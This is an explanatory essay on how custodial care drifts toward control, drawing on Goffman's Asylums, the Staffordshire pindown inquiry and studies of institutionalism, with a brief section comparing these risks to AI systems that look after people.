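# How custodial care drifts toward control, and what that implies for caretaker AI

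## What custodial care is and what counts as drift toward control

Custodial care is care in which the carer also controls much of the person's daily life, such as where they go, when they eat and whom they see. The phrase also has narrower uses. In elder care it often means non-medical help with washing, dressing and eating, while historians use it for institutions that kept people without treating them. Find & Connect's *Custodial Care*, a glossary entry on an Australian history website, describes psychiatric hospitals up to the 1960s that regarded children with intellectual disabilities as incurable and held them "for their own protection and the protection of society".

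Asylums and long-stay hospitals are at the far end of the range of custodial care. The sociologist Erving Goffman called such places total institutions, where people live, work and sleep under one authority, cut off from wider society. Nursing homes, children's homes and disability units usually allow more contact with the outside world, but staff still set the timetable and often hold the door code. A welfare agency houses nobody, but it belongs in the range when it attaches conditions to help, because an official who can cut payments or care hours can determine whether a disabled person gets out of bed before noon. Here, "resident" means anyone who receives care or help from any of these institutions, including a claimant who lives at home.

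### Dependence, exit and judgement

Unlike hotel guests, residents who dislike their care have at best a limited ability to complain, refuse to pay or leave. In *Towards an explanation of the corruption of care*, Wardhaugh and Wilding (1993) reviewed two decades of scandals in British hospitals and homes. They noted that most victims relied on staff for basic needs, knew little about how the organisation worked and had little idea how to hold anyone to account. Staff had almost absolute power over them but little say in how their own work was organised, a combination Wardhaugh and Wilding thought dangerous.

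Leaving custodial care is usually hard. A frail person may have sold their house, a child may be under a court order, and a claimant who leaves loses their benefits. The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* gives disabled people the right to choose where and with whom they live, probably because few of them had that choice.

Custodial care differs from ordinary dependence mainly in that other people also doubt the resident's judgement. In *House mother normal?*, Cornish-Dale (2013) described volunteering at a nursing home in Dorset with about forty residents, whose average age was 87. Experienced carers taught him to "turn off" his emotions and to treat an insult or a thrown glass of water as the act of someone who did not know what they were doing. This was kind to residents with dementia. But only a minority had a diagnosis, nobody could be sure about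 the rest, and carers feared that a wrong guess would distress somebody. So they took the same stance toward everyone, including a 94-year-old who liked to discuss Berkeley's philosophy, and staff who see a resident this way can mistake an objection for a symptom.

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires carers to presume that a person can make a decision until someone establishes otherwise. Before treating a person as unable to decide, carers must take all practicable steps to help them do so, and they may not infer incapacity merely from an unwise choice.

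### Drift, and three things that resemble it

Drift toward control is a gradual change in which safety, order or compliance replaces the resident's own good as the working aim of care. It can happen without anyone deciding on it. The working aim is the one that determines what staff do when they are busy, and it may have little to do with the aim the institution advertises. The resident's own good means flourishing, a life that goes well by the person's own standards, with relationships, activity, choice and growth as well as freedom from injury.

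Wardhaugh and Wilding argue that care drifts toward control in organisations whose managers set no clear objectives. Staff need some order to provide care, and keeping order becomes their main aim. Scarce resources speed this up. North Ward at Farleigh Hospital in England took the most difficult male patients in its hospital group, and forty of them lived in one large room with too few staff and too little equipment. In 1971, the committee that investigated the hospital judged the staff's handling of them "probably unnecessarily robust". The deputy medical superintendent admitted that he did not know how the ward's patients spent their day. Wardhaugh and Wilding called their analysis preliminary and drew their main illustration from a single scandal, so it is better evidence that this drift has happened than that it is inevitable.

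Care can drift toward control without a cruel individual. The early British hospital inquiries first looked for one, as people tend to, but gave up the "bad apple" theory when the evidence led them back to the organisation. Cornish-Dale volunteered in a nursing home that the regulator rated highly, where residents and carers were fond of each other and he never saw physical or verbal abuse. The carers still stopped treating residents as answerable for their own acts. This is one volunteer's account of one home, and Cornish-Dale leaves open whether the carers' stance leads to mistreatment. But cruelty can grow where care has drifted. Wardhaugh and Wilding use "corruption of care" for an active betrayal of the values on which a care organisation supposedly rests, and they thought the gap between routine control and corruption "dangerously small".

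Neglect means that residents don't get the care they need, as when nobody comes or nobody changes a dressing. Where care has drifted toward control, staff may be working hard, but at the wrong thing. Both can occur in the same home. Stevens, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *The provision of person‐centred care for care home residents with stroke*, observed four London care homes for about twelve hours each and interviewed 24 managers, staff, residents and relatives. Staff named safety as their priority, and some used wheelchairs to move residents who could have walked with help, which is a form of control. Yet in two of the homes, staff also neglected safety by giving meals to residents who were slumped in chairs or lying back in bed, which raises the risk of inhaling food. Lack of time seems to lie behind both practices, and gaps in training probably contributed to the second.

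Restriction that a resident needs is harder to tell from drift. A restrictive practice is anything that limits a resident's movement, choice or privacy. The Australian Government's *Restrictive practices in aged care* lists five types:

- chemical restraint, the use of a drug to control behaviour and not to treat a diagnosed illness
- environmental restraint, such as a locked door
- mechanical restraint, such as a belt or bed rail
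- physical restraint, which means holding the person
- seclusion, which means shutting them away alone

That list omits surveillance and, arguably, wheelchairs that staff fetch to save time, so the broader definition is more useful for spotting drift. None of these measures is wrong in itself. A locked door, for example, can stop a confused man from wandering onto a main road at night.

### Four questions to ask of a restriction

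A reader can put four questions to any rule or device in a care setting.

1. **Who gains from it?** The answer should be the resident, or someone whom the resident might otherwise harm. A quieter shift, or less chance of blame, is a gain for the staff.
2. **Did anyone try something milder?** It is not enough that staff thought about it and assumed it would fail.
3. **Does it end?** There should be a date, or a condition that the resident can actually meet.
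4. **Can the resident contest it?** That takes somebody outside the chain of command who can overturn the decision, and often a second person to speak for a resident who cannot.

A restriction that does badly on these is probably drift, however kindly staff apply it.

Existing law contains much of this. Under Article 12 of the UN convention, measures affecting a person's legal capacity must be free of conflict of interest, proportional, as short as possible and open to regular review by an independent and impartial body. The article concerns who may decide on a person's behalf, so it applies to bed rails and locked doors only by analogy. The Australian rules apply to care homes directly. Providers must use and document alternatives before they consider a restriction, choose the least restrictive form for the shortest time, obtain informed consent from the resident or a substitute decision-maker,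 and review the measure regularly. The regulator, the Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission, adds in *Restrictive practices* that the restriction must be proportionate to the risk of harm. These rules allow restriction only to prevent harm, but a home can easily describe its own convenience in those terms, which is a reason to ask more directly who gains from the restriction.

The Mental Capacity Act requires anyone who decides for a person without capacity to act in that person's best interests. The UN committee on disability rights rejects this standard for adults and holds, in a passage that the Atlas of Torture database reproduces, that the person's "will and preferences" must replace it. A wheelchair that prevents a fall may serve an old woman's best interests, as a doctor sees them, but go against her will. Where a resident can say what she wants, the committee's standard is harder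 to abuse, because the carer does not get to answer for her. It helps less when a resident no longer expresses any clear wish, because someone still has to interpret her will.

### Fifteen steps to the toilet

One resident in the London study had survived a stroke and could walk the fifteen steps to the toilet and back with a stick and a helper on the weaker side. When a researcher asked how walking felt, the resident answered, "Just to stand is wonderful!" Some staff helped with the walk, but at busy times others tended to use a wheelchair.

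Dignity of risk is the principle that people are entitled to take reasonable risks, because removing all risk also removes much of what makes life worth living. Robert Perske put the phrase into print in 1972, writing about people with intellectual disabilities, and meant only prudent risks. Walking thirty steps with a helper seems prudent, though staff are right to worry that a fall could break a hip. Sitting can also do harm. A relative of another resident told Stevens and colleagues that their parent had walked into the home and had since lost mobility through too much time in a wheelchair. *Community-engaged intervention mapping for developing the DIGNITY program*, a paper on rural nursing homes, counts the loss of identity, autonomy and friendships among the risks to residents. Such losses have been studied less. *Understanding Risks in the Care of People With Dementia*, a review of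 work on hospital care, found that studies concentrate on physical dangers such as falls. The number of falls can then become a proxy measure, used in place of what matters, and a home can improve it by keeping people in their chairs.

The least restrictive option is the rule that carers may restrict someone only if nothing milder would meet the same need. The Mental Capacity Act has a softer version, which requires the decision-maker to consider whether a less restrictive course would achieve the purpose as effectively. Griffiths, in *What the ‘least restrictive option’ means under the Mental Capacity Act*, reports that some professionals fear the principle means letting people do whatever they like. Griffiths advises starting with what the person wants to do. Here the person wants to walk, and the stick and the helper's arm already make that possible. If they stopped being enough, staff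 could try a frame, or have a second carer follow with the wheelchair, before ruling out the walk.

The busy-hour wheelchair does badly on the four questions. It benefits staff by saving them time. A milder option exists, since their own colleagues use it. The practice has no end point and recurs at each handover and mealtime. The resident tried to contest it by telling staff about the fifteen steps, but they still brought the chair. The same wheelchair would be a justified restriction if the resident fainted on standing, a physiotherapist had already tried a walking frame, the home would review the decision in two weeks, and a daughter could take the matter to someone outside the home.

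Fear of blame seems to explain what the staff did better than laziness does. An activity coordinator in the study said that workers who act on their own initiative get the blame if something goes wrong. Murray, Gillis and colleagues (2025), in *Developing Dignity of Risk Education*, collected more than 600 surveys from health staff in Nova Scotia. Most respondents had known little or nothing about dignity of risk, but once they learned what it was, most thought it at least moderately important. They named obstacles including a "hyperfocus" on safety, paternalism, ageism and fear of liability. These are the staff's own explanations, and nobody has checked them against what happens on the wards, but they fit the London homes well. These pressures do not make drift inevitable. Managers at two of those homes said they would accept more risk to give residents a better life, and one would let residents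 who understood the danger to their skin sit out of bed for long periods.

### Caretaker AI

Caretaker AI is an AI system that looks after people and has some power over what they can do or receive. These systems use very different technologies, so it is more useful to sort them by how much power they have. Monitoring systems have the least. In vision-based monitoring, for example, cameras and software read a person's movement, pulse or breathing and alert staff. The resident loses some privacy, and any other effects depend on how staff respond. Systems that allocate help have more power because their output can set a person's weekly care hours or benefit payment, and an error may leave that person without a carer or with a debt. A system with broad charge of people's welfare would have the most power, but so far it exists only as a proposal.

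Some products do not fit neatly on one level. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how 45 people with cognitive impairment used conversational health assistants, cognitive training tools and companion software. Protective features, including limits on what the AI could do and a role for carers in decisions, helped people with severe impairment but could restrict those with mild impairment. As impairment deepened, the conflict between safety and autonomy became harder to see because users were less able to notice or resist a constraint. Judging such a system by the number of complaints would therefore make it look best for the people least able to complain. All eleven people with severe impairment took part through a doctor or relative, so the evidence that protection suited them comes from the carers' side.

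Caretaker AI could put people in the same position as residents of institutions, dependent on a system they cannot easily leave and whose operators may discount their objections. Institutions offer decades of evidence about what happens to well-intentioned care under those conditions, so the comparison is worth testing. It could fail because much of the drift in institutions came from tired, frightened and badly supported staff. Software does not get tired or fear for its job, although the people who buy and run it may.

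## St Elizabeths Hospital: Goffman's account of the total institution

St Elizabeths was a federal psychiatric hospital in Washington, DC, with more than 7,000 patients in the mid-1950s. Most left within weeks or months, but those who did not recover could spend the rest of their lives there. Goffman did a year of fieldwork at the hospital and drew on it for *Asylums* (1961), a book of four linked essays. Gambino (2013) critically revisits the hospital's records in *Erving Goffman's Asylums and Institutional Culture in the Mid-twentieth-century United States*, and writes that few academic studies have had as many readers or as much influence on public policy as *Asylums*.

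### A year on the wards

Goffman worked as an assistant to the athletic director and, if anyone pressed him, said he was a student of recreation and community life. He spent his days with patients, according to his preface, which is quoted in Preserved Stories' *In Asylums (1961) Goffman analyzes the inner workings of total institutions*. He avoided sociable contact with staff, refused to carry a key and did not sleep on the wards. Only a few senior managers knew what he was doing. Before he started, he had insisted on freedom to report his findings "without fear of censorship", and Gambino suspects that he planned a broad critique from the beginning.

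This gave him a close view of what patients did during the day. He saw little of the nights or of how staff talked among themselves. He collected no numerical data and had no comparison group. He wanted to understand the hospital as patients experienced it, but Gambino found no sign in the book that Goffman had interviewed them in detail. Goffman admitted taking the patients' side, which he justified by saying that psychiatrists had written almost all the earlier literature.

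### How a person becomes an inmate

Most people sleep, work and play in different places, with different companions and under different authorities. In a total institution the barriers between these parts of life break down. Goffman, in *Extracts from Erving Goffman*, a selection from his books, lists four features:

1. All of life goes on in one place under one authority.
2. Each person does each daily activity alongside a large batch of others, whom staff treat alike and require to do the same thing together.
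3. Officials fix the day's timetable in advance and impose it from above.
4. The activities form a single plan, which supposedly serves the institution's official aims.

In *Total institutions*, Jones and Fowles (1984) call the second feature "batch living". All four features also occur outside total institutions. A farm family may live and work in the same place, but nobody directs its members through the day as a group.

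A small staff supervises a large group of inmates, Goffman's word for all residents, from patients to monks. Staff often work an eight-hour day and have a life outside, while inmates have little contact with the outside world. Each side tends to see the other through hostile stereotypes. Staff also decide what inmates are told about their own future, and Jones and Fowles regard withholding this information as one of the staff's main sources of power.

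On admission, staff may take a life history, weigh and fingerprint the newcomer, list and store their possessions, bathe them and issue institutional clothes. Goffman thought admission would be better called "trimming" or "programming", because it shapes a person into something the administration can process smoothly. The newcomer loses the things and relationships by which they and others knew who they were. He called this mortification of the self and thought it was often unintentional. Wardhaugh and Wilding see the same rituals as a step toward the corruption of care, but believe that institutions mean to humiliate. Goffman's account fits the drift toward control better, since a clerk who lists a patient's belongings is usually only trying to make a complete record.

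Once staff control ordinary liberties, they can run a privilege system, handing those liberties back as rewards for obedience. An inmate may have to ask humbly for a glass of water or a light for a cigarette. Such rewards look petty from outside but matter a great deal to someone who has almost nothing else. The rules may also be vague, so inmates break them without knowing it.

An inmate who resists any of this can run into what Goffman called looping, in which staff take self-defence as further evidence against the person. In *Characteristics of Total Institutions*, Goffman traces looping to the loss of the separation that people outside can keep between parts of their lives. An employer seldom learns how an employee behaved at dinner, but a patient who shouts about a locked door at breakfast may find that the doctor knows about it by the afternoon and regards it as a symptom. Looping makes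 it very hard to contest a restriction from inside, because complaining damages the patient's credibility.

Patients still found ways around the system. Goffman called these habitual ways of using forbidden means or getting forbidden things "secondary adjustments". Together they made up what he called the institution's "underlife". At St Elizabeths they ranged from banging a cup on the table to a small trade in candy and cigarettes. Patients also sought out "free places", where staff exercised less authority than usual and the mood was more relaxed than on the wards.

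Inmates adapted in four broad ways, which Jones and Fowles summarise as withdrawing, fighting back, pretending to agree, and sincerely adopting the institution's view of them. The authorities accepted only the last and could treat the others as reasons to keep a patient longer. A patient's withdrawal might therefore be a symptom of illness, a reaction to the ward, or both, and Goffman's method gave him no way to tell which.

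### Humane standards and efficiency

Goffman found that staff faced a constant conflict between humane standards and institutional efficiency. Becker (2007), in *The Politics of Presentation*, points out that Goffman analysed staff duties as work, comparable with other work except that its material is people. Staff have a great many inmates and must respect each one as an end in many different ways. Goffman compared their difficulties to those of a government.

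Laundry is a simple example. To return each resident's own shirt, staff have to label and sort the clothes and remember whose is whose, every week. Handing out whatever fits is much faster, and staff can end up doing it without disliking the residents. This happened in two British children's hospitals that researchers studied in the 1960s, where staff washed the clothes and gave them to different children.

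Institutions explain such practices in different ways. A convent may say that giving up one's belongings is good for the soul, and an army may cite readiness for battle. Goffman considered these explanations rationalisations for practices that came from managing many people in a small space at low cost.

Staff can also use an institution's official aim to defend whatever they do. In a passage quoted in Siegler and Osmond's *Goffman's Model of Mental Illness*, Goffman observed that a medical outlook can guide a decision about a drug dose, but can equally account for mealtimes or the way staff fold the linen. This may be his most useful point about drift, because staff who have a clinical reason for every rule can fail to notice that some rules exist for their own convenience. They may therefore be unreliable judges of who gains from a restriction. Goffman has less evidence for this point than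 for his claims about patients, because he kept his distance from the staff.

### A score for children's units

King, Raynes and Tizard (1971), in *Patterns of Residential Care*, turned these ideas into a measurement. They began with four large British institutions: two sites made up of cottage homes for children in care, a hospital for children with learning disabilities and a paediatric hospital. None was a total institution by Goffman's definition, but some came much closer than others. Their Child Management Scale covered four things:

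- rigid routine, in which the timetable stays the same whatever a child needs
- block treatment, which is much the same as batch living
- depersonalisation, such as a lack of personal belongings
- social distance between staff and children

A low score meant that staff organised the day around the children. The cottages scored between 0 and 6, the paediatric wards between 17 and 22, and the wards for children with learning disabilities between 23 and 30. In the hospitals, a toothbrush was the only personal item that every child had, and the children almost never saw anyone prepare food. Most were in bed by seven, while bedtimes in the cottages ranged from half past six to ten.

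The hospital children had more severe disabilities, which might have explained the gap. So the researchers ran a second study in eight local authority hostels, five hospital wards and three voluntary homes. They included only children aged 5 to 16 who could walk and had a severe learning disability. They interviewed staff and observed them for fixed periods.

It mattered to the scores whether staff were on duty when children needed them and whether the same staff stayed with the children. Differences in the children's disabilities, institution size and the official ratio of children to staff did not account for the scores. The first study had already cast doubt on size, since all four institutions housed between 307 and 377 children yet scored at opposite ends of the scale.

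The head of the unit mattered most. Heads of the child-oriented units talked to children one and a half times as much as other heads did and were far less likely to ignore them. They also shared more of the junior staff's tasks, and the juniors followed their example. These heads also had more power to make decisions. Heads without that power spent more time carrying messages to the people who had it. On the hospital wards in the first study, staff did no purchasing and had no petty cash.

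Training also made a difference. In the hostels and voluntary homes, heads trained in child care talked to children more and rejected them less than heads trained in nursing, so hospital buildings cannot be the whole explanation.

The study covered only sixteen establishments and did not assign heads to units at random. Warm people may have chosen to work in hostels, in which case giving a ward sister a budget would achieve less than these results suggest. The scale also measures what staff do, not how well the children are, though it is encouraging that children with Down's syndrome were better at feeding themselves and speaking in the hostels and voluntary homes than in the hospitals. The findings also qualify Wardhaugh and Wilding's view that scarce resources speed up drift. More staff may help little if they are on duty at the wrong hours or have to ask permission for everything.

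### How much of the withdrawal came from the ward

In 1959 the British psychiatrist Russell Barton argued that hospitals caused much of the apathy of long-stay patients, and called the condition institutional neurosis. But schizophrenia can itself make people withdrawn and emotionally flat, and they may speak little. To test such claims, researchers therefore had to measure patients and their surroundings separately and see whether the two changed together.

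J. K. Wing and G. W. Brown measured the social environment of women with schizophrenia in three British mental hospitals. They recorded which personal possessions a patient kept, how often she had contact with staff, how often she moved from one place to another and what she did all day. They surveyed all three hospitals in 1960 and 1964 and two of them in 1962, and collected further data in 1968. Carstairs (1971), in *Schizophrenia*, a review of their book, praised the care with which they defined a poor social environment.

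*Changes in patients and environment, 1960–1964* (Wing, 1970) also describes how the investigators guarded against seeing what they hoped to see. A different person counted the possessions each time, different nurses usually supplied the information, and the investigators did not look up their earlier notes. They predicted that better surroundings would reduce flatness, poverty of speech and withdrawal, mainly in the patients whose own surroundings had changed. They expected less effect on florid symptoms, such as delusions, and thought that changes in medication would not explain the improvement.

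In 1960 the patients with the poorest surroundings were also the most withdrawn. All three hospitals then improved, and patients whose daily lives became richer improved more than the others. Carstairs reported that neither their drugs nor their original condition accounted for the difference. *Institutionalism and schizophrenia* (Wing, 1970) concluded that the environment produced "a substantial proportion, though by no means all" of these patients' disability. Later researchers described the same result more cautiously, as a weak causal relationship in some of the patients. Nobody had assigned the improvements at random, so staff may have offered more to women who already seemed brighter. Poor surroundings probably explained part of the withdrawal, and illness probably explained much of the rest.

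Length of stay had a clearer effect on what patients wanted. Wing reported in *The nature of institutionalism in mental hospitals* that the longer patients had been in hospital, the less favourably they viewed leaving, whatever their age or clinical condition. He considered this gradual acquiescence the central feature of institutionalism. In his earlier study, patients who had stayed longer did not have worse symptoms, although he could not rule out a rapid decline in the first two years.

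Thirty years later, *Institutionalism and Schizophrenia 30 Years on* (Curson, Pantelis and colleagues, 1992) used the same measures at a fourth British hospital. The link between poor surroundings and withdrawal was much weaker, and patients who had stayed longer were no longer more reluctant to leave. The patients were about as ill as those of 1960 but spent even more time doing nothing than patients in the worst of the three original hospitals. Four-fifths did nothing for more than five hours a day, although the hospital had far more nurses per patient. After decades of discharges, the remaining patients were perhaps those a better ward could help least. The idle hours are harder to excuse, and they fit King, Raynes and Tizard's finding that having more staff does little by itself.

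### Was Goffman fair?

Goffman did his fieldwork at one hospital, though he compared it with published accounts of prisons, monasteries, ships and camps. Jones and Fowles defend the total institution as an ideal type, a deliberately simplified model against which to compare real places. That is a reasonable defence of the concept, but such a model cannot show how common the conditions Goffman described were. St Elizabeths had also historically spent more per patient than nearly any other hospital in the country, so if anything, conditions for patients elsewhere were probably worse.

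Gambino's more serious charge is that Goffman played down evidence that did not fit his account. From the 1940s, patients at St Elizabeths took part in group therapy, psychodrama and dance, ran two newspapers and elected ward governments. An internal survey in 1958 found 28 therapy and activity groups. One patient told a journalist, "When I dance, I'm somebody." Goffman knew about much of this but described group therapy as indoctrination, the newspapers as "house organs" and self-government as another means of control. Yet a nurse who worked with one ward's council saw its members gain confidence and self-respect. In the 1960s, patients in the forensic division, which held people sent by the courts, organised and won freer visiting rules and a circulating library.

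Some of these gains came after Goffman left, and the new activities reached acute wards more than long-stay wards. Gambino concedes that the people who suffered most were unlikely to write for a newspaper, but one contributor still described the hospital as a place "where they pray for the dead / and bury the living". Goffman watched patients from good wards act out on stage the bad conditions of the past, while equally bad conditions existed a few buildings away. He seems to have been right about the back wards but too quick to assume that the other wards were like them.

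Becker defends Goffman's method against the suspicion that it is morally confused. Goffman chose neutral terms, such as "echelon" where others might write "domination", because the usual vocabulary would have committed him to the psychiatrists' view of their patients. Neutral terms help avoid loaded language, but a writer who uses them can still slant an account by choosing which events to describe.

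Critics also object that Goffman neglected illness. He explained much strange behaviour as a reasonable response to the hospital, but Wing and Brown's results suggest that this explains only part of it. The objection does not refute his account of looping, because a woman may have delusions and still be right that someone took her clothes. According to Gambino, Goffman wrote more sympathetically about mental illness in a later essay, particularly about its effect on families.

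Institutions are less closed than Goffman's model implies. Jones and Fowles note that none is completely closed, because staff, visitors, inspectors and supplies cross the boundary all the time. *Residential care institutions for people with disabilities in Russia*, a study based on participant observation, found total control in the homes' formal structure and in the way staff talked, but not in everyday dealings between people. Official rules are therefore a poor guide to how a home treats its residents. Residents may have more freedom than the rules allow, but if that freedom depends on a kind member of staff, it can disappear when the shift changes.

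Some patients valued the hospital as a refuge. When a film about a brutal asylum came out in 1948, a patient at St Elizabeths wrote indignantly that nobody there suffered such treatment. Researchers returned about twenty years after Goffman and found both the institutionalisation and the secondary adjustments he had described. *Asylums revisited*, which reported their findings, nevertheless doubted that institutional life was always wrong and suggested that it might suit some people best. It would be condescending to dismiss every patient who wants to stay. But Wing's finding about length of stay makes their preference hard to interpret, because patients who have found a refuge and patients who have given up on the outside world may both say they do not want to leave. Patients who have also tried living elsewhere, with adequate support, are better able to compare.

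## The pindown children's homes: how a punishment became routine care

Goffman could not watch the routines at St Elizabeths begin, because they were already old when he arrived. The beginnings of pindown are much better documented, partly because staff described much of it in log books at the time. Pindown was a regime of isolation used in some children's homes in Staffordshire, an English county, from November 1983 to October 1989. In 1990 the county appointed Allan Levy, a barrister, and Barbara Kahan, a child care specialist, to investigate. According to *The Pindown Report*, a summary of their findings in Therapeutic Care Journal, they heard 153 witnesses and read about 150,000 pages. They counted 132 children who had gone through pindown, 81 boys and 51 girls, the youngest of them nine. Wardhaugh and Wilding call the total a conservative estimate.

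### What happened to the children

A child entering pindown had to undress, take a bath and put on nightclothes or shorts. Staff then kept the child apart in a room, often a cold one, without belongings or company. *Missing years of abuse in children's homes* (Stein, 2006) lists the elements of "total pindown" from the county's own documents, including asking permission to go to the toilet and having no visits, no reading or writing materials and no school. Conversation with staff was a privilege the child had to earn. Under the written rules, staff ignored or refused a child's first request for anything. One young person had to copy names and addresses out of the telephone directory, starting at A.

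The longest single stay was 84 days. One girl went through pindown twelve times between the ages of eleven and fourteen. Another told the inquiry that she became so depressed she took an overdose, and that this was the only way she got out. Levy and Kahan judged the conditions worse than the armed forces' rules allowed in military detention.

Staff described all this as therapy. Children wrote out their past misdeeds, supposedly to gain self-awareness, and attended review meetings where staff deliberately provoked conflict so that people would say what they thought. One boy had more than fifty such meetings in five years. Pindown seems to have borrowed from "time out" in behaviour therapy, the seclusion of hospital patients, and secure communities where offenders describe their crimes in detail. David Foreman, a doctor quoted in the inquiry report, said it combined the dangerous parts of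 almost all these therapies with none of their safeguards. Nobody had sought psychiatric, psychological or educational advice about any of the children.

Some staff saw pindown as a way to deter children from entering care, rather than to treat them. One wrote that care was being "presented as a totally negative experience". Unlike a treatment, which should stop when the child improves, a deterrent has to be unpleasant for everyone. Stein calls pindown "sanctioned abuse" because staff practised it openly and their organisation either approved it or failed to stop it.

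There was a case for controlling some of these children. Several had committed offences, and one worker told Wardhaugh that a twelve-year-old had recently hit a colleague. A child who runs away may also be in danger. Stein describes the opposite failure, in which staff let young people leave a home knowing that pimps would pick them up around the corner. But the law already provided for such children. Virginia Bottomley, the health minister, told Parliament that a home needed a court order to lock up a young person for more than 72 hours, and that inspectors had to visit secure units regularly (Hansard, 1991). Staffordshire had no approval to run such a unit. Its staff isolated children without a court order, a time limit or an outside check, and eventually stopped requiring that the child had run away.

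### From three runaways to every new arrival

In April 1983, under pressure to cut spending, the county turned most of its children's homes into family centres and the rest into units for semi-independent living. The homes were overcrowded, and managers set staffing by the official number of beds rather than the number of children. They also cut domestic staff, so care workers did the laundry. By June the reorganisation was in serious trouble.

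In November three boys ran away from a family centre. Staff isolated them at 245 Hartshill Road in Stoke-on-Trent, where the former staff accommodation became a "special unit". The boys took a cold shower, slept on mattresses without bedding and had to hop around a concrete square in their underwear. That month Tony Latham, the social worker in charge of the family centres, wrote a memorandum setting out the punishments available at Hartshill Road. He also wrote that pindown "should seldom be used".

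The figures below come from Therapeutic Care Journal, except the number of children for 1985, which is Wardhaugh and Wilding's estimate for a typical year in the middle of the period. Some children appear in more than one year.

| Year | Children in pindown | Longest single stay |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 (from November) | 5 | 12 days |
| 1984 | 19 | 37 days |
| 1985 | 20–30 | 84 days |
| 1986 | 27 | 37 days |
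| 1987 | 30 | 25 days |
| 1988 | 50 | 64 days |
| 1989 (to October) | 28 | 27 days |

From 1984 to 1986, staff repeatedly used pindown to respond to trouble. Other homes sent children to Hartshill Road for running away, playing truant or stealing. Between August 1985 and the end of 1986, staff wrote 272 "programmes", nearly half of them unsigned. In early 1986 the unit got its first home tutor, a cook and daily deliveries of bread and milk. These changes made life there less harsh, but they also helped make an emergency arrangement permanent.

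In 1987 Hartshill Road began admitting children directly, and by 1989 its team leader described pindown as standard procedure for any child who entered. Wardhaugh and Wilding presume that staff wanted to establish their authority at once, before a child broke a rule. Some children who were not in residential care got a "trial pindown" for missing school. Their social worker would then appear to rescue them and negotiate their return to class. By 1988 the staff who had set up the regime had moved on. Their successors inherited it as the way the unit worked, which probably made them less likely to ask what it was for.

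The rise in 1988 came as the county prepared another reorganisation. It was winding down Riverside, a residential home with its own school, and the family centres expected to take more young offenders. Staff had written in the log books that their unit was like a time bomb. Wardhaugh and Wilding link both the start of pindown and its peak to such pressure, but they do not call it the direct cause. Their caution is sensible because the county reorganised its services three times in six years, so almost any increase would have fallen close to a reorganisation. Direct admissions would have raised the numbers anyway.

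### Why nobody stopped it

Staffordshire's spending on social services was the second lowest in England and Wales, and Latham offered a cheap answer to a problem that other managers did not want. A former director told the inquiry that there had been a clear decision to leave Latham alone as long as he "produced the goods", which meant keeping the homes quiet. The absence of trouble was taken as a sign of good care, and since nobody evaluated the regime, nobody could tell whether it helped the children. Middle managers learned that anyone who raised a concern about standards risked looking inefficient.

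Several formal checks existed but had little effect. In February 1984 an official visitor, Fred Hill, warned that the unit might be breaking the regulations on children's homes. Managers commissioned a report from him and then ignored his recommendations on clothing, education and staff sleeping on the premises. Later visitors sometimes asked questions, but somebody softened or removed their critical comments before the reports reached councillors. The children had no formal complaints procedure until September 1988.

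Government inspectors visited in 1987 as part of a general review of family centres. They criticised the county's management and supervision, but their report did not mention pindown, and the staff who ran it took this as a "green light". In a written answer in Hansard (1991), Bottomley said that Levy and Kahan were satisfied that nobody had told the inspectors about it. Nobody had shown them the unit either. The inspectors therefore had no view on pindown, but staff could still cite the visit in its defence, which suggests that an inspection that misses a practice may protect it more than no inspection would.

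People outside the department brought pindown to an end. In autumn 1989 a girl jumped out of a window at Hartshill Road. On 2 October her solicitor, Kevin Williams, telephoned the deputy director of social services, and the director soon ordered the unit to stop using pindown. Williams made two children wards of court, and on 13 October the High Court prohibited the practice. A local councillor, Christina Jebb, had called for an inquiry for several years, according to a member of Parliament who praised her in the debate. The council leader still publicly regretted that pindown had been closed in April 1990. The county set up the inquiry that June, four days after a television documentary.

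A minister reported in Hansard (1992) that inspectors who returned later had found no practices like pindown. But some standards of care were still unacceptable, and the county had not fully carried out recommendations from a 1990 inspection. A court can forbid a cruel regime in a day, but the home will still have untrained staff and overcrowding.

### Eight propositions about the corruption of care

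Wardhaugh was doing research in the area while pindown was in use. She and Wilding used pindown to illustrate a general explanation of the corruption of care. They asked what weakens the ordinary inhibitions of people who are not especially cruel, and proposed eight answers.

1. **Staff stop applying normal moral concern to residents.** The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, writing about the Holocaust, argued that people feel responsible for those who are close to them and less so for anyone they can treat as a category. Wardhaugh and Wilding call the gap moral distance. In pindown, undressing and isolation created it. A worker joked in the log book about feeling like a waiter, because a girl kept knocking to ask for basic things.
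2. **Staff have great power over residents and little in the organisation.** Pindown staff controlled a child's access to the toilet but had little control over their own working conditions.
3. **Hard work with a group that society undervalues becomes a matter of getting by.** Order then comes first, and managers ask few questions while it holds. One log entry described the job as containing too many children in too little space.
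4. **Managers fail to lead.** Without clear aims, order displaces care. In 1990 eighteen team managers complained to the director that the department lacked structure, direction and a coherent philosophy.
5. **The organisation is closed and inward-looking.** New ideas do not arrive, and critics risk isolation. A newcomer compared joining the Staffordshire department to travelling back in time. One worker who called pindown illegal had just come from another county.
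6. **Nobody has to answer for what happens.** Managers tolerated pindown without ever formally authorising it, so it was hard to say who was responsible.
7. **Some ways of organising work make abuse easier.** These include large institutions, steep hierarchies, concentrations of the most difficult residents, bureaucracy and too much deference to professionals. At first, staff used their discretion to decide which children to isolate. Later they isolated everyone, but it still looked like professional judgement.
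8. **Some residents are easy to discount.** Children in care had a reputation for trouble, and staff interpreted what they did accordingly. When a girl said she had asthma, a worker wondered whether she was seeking attention. Staff blamed a boy for prolonging his own isolation by, among other things, calling out of the window to two girls who were also in pindown.

The claim about power deserves the most weight because it explains how people who felt helpless could behave so harshly. Hartshill Road had only one worker with any social work qualification, and at times in 1984 nobody was on duty. The workers could not refuse new children or stop the next reorganisation, but they could decide whether a child had clothes, heat and company. When one girl said she was freezing, staff recorded a "stroppy attitude" and the need for "heavier tactics" in the log. They also noted that the fuse was missing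 from the electric fire in her bedroom. Wardhaugh and Wilding suggest that staff whose organisation treats them as if they don't matter may come to treat others the same way. They present this as an association, not a proven cause.

It describes the care workers better than it describes Latham, who had wide discretion when he devised pindown. The workers who kept pindown going had very little. Giving them more say might have helped, but Latham needed somebody to check what he was doing.

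Several of the propositions overlap. Moral distance, for instance, depends partly on who the residents are, and poor accountability is hard to separate from poor management. That makes it difficult to find a home with only one of these conditions.

### Homes under the same pressure

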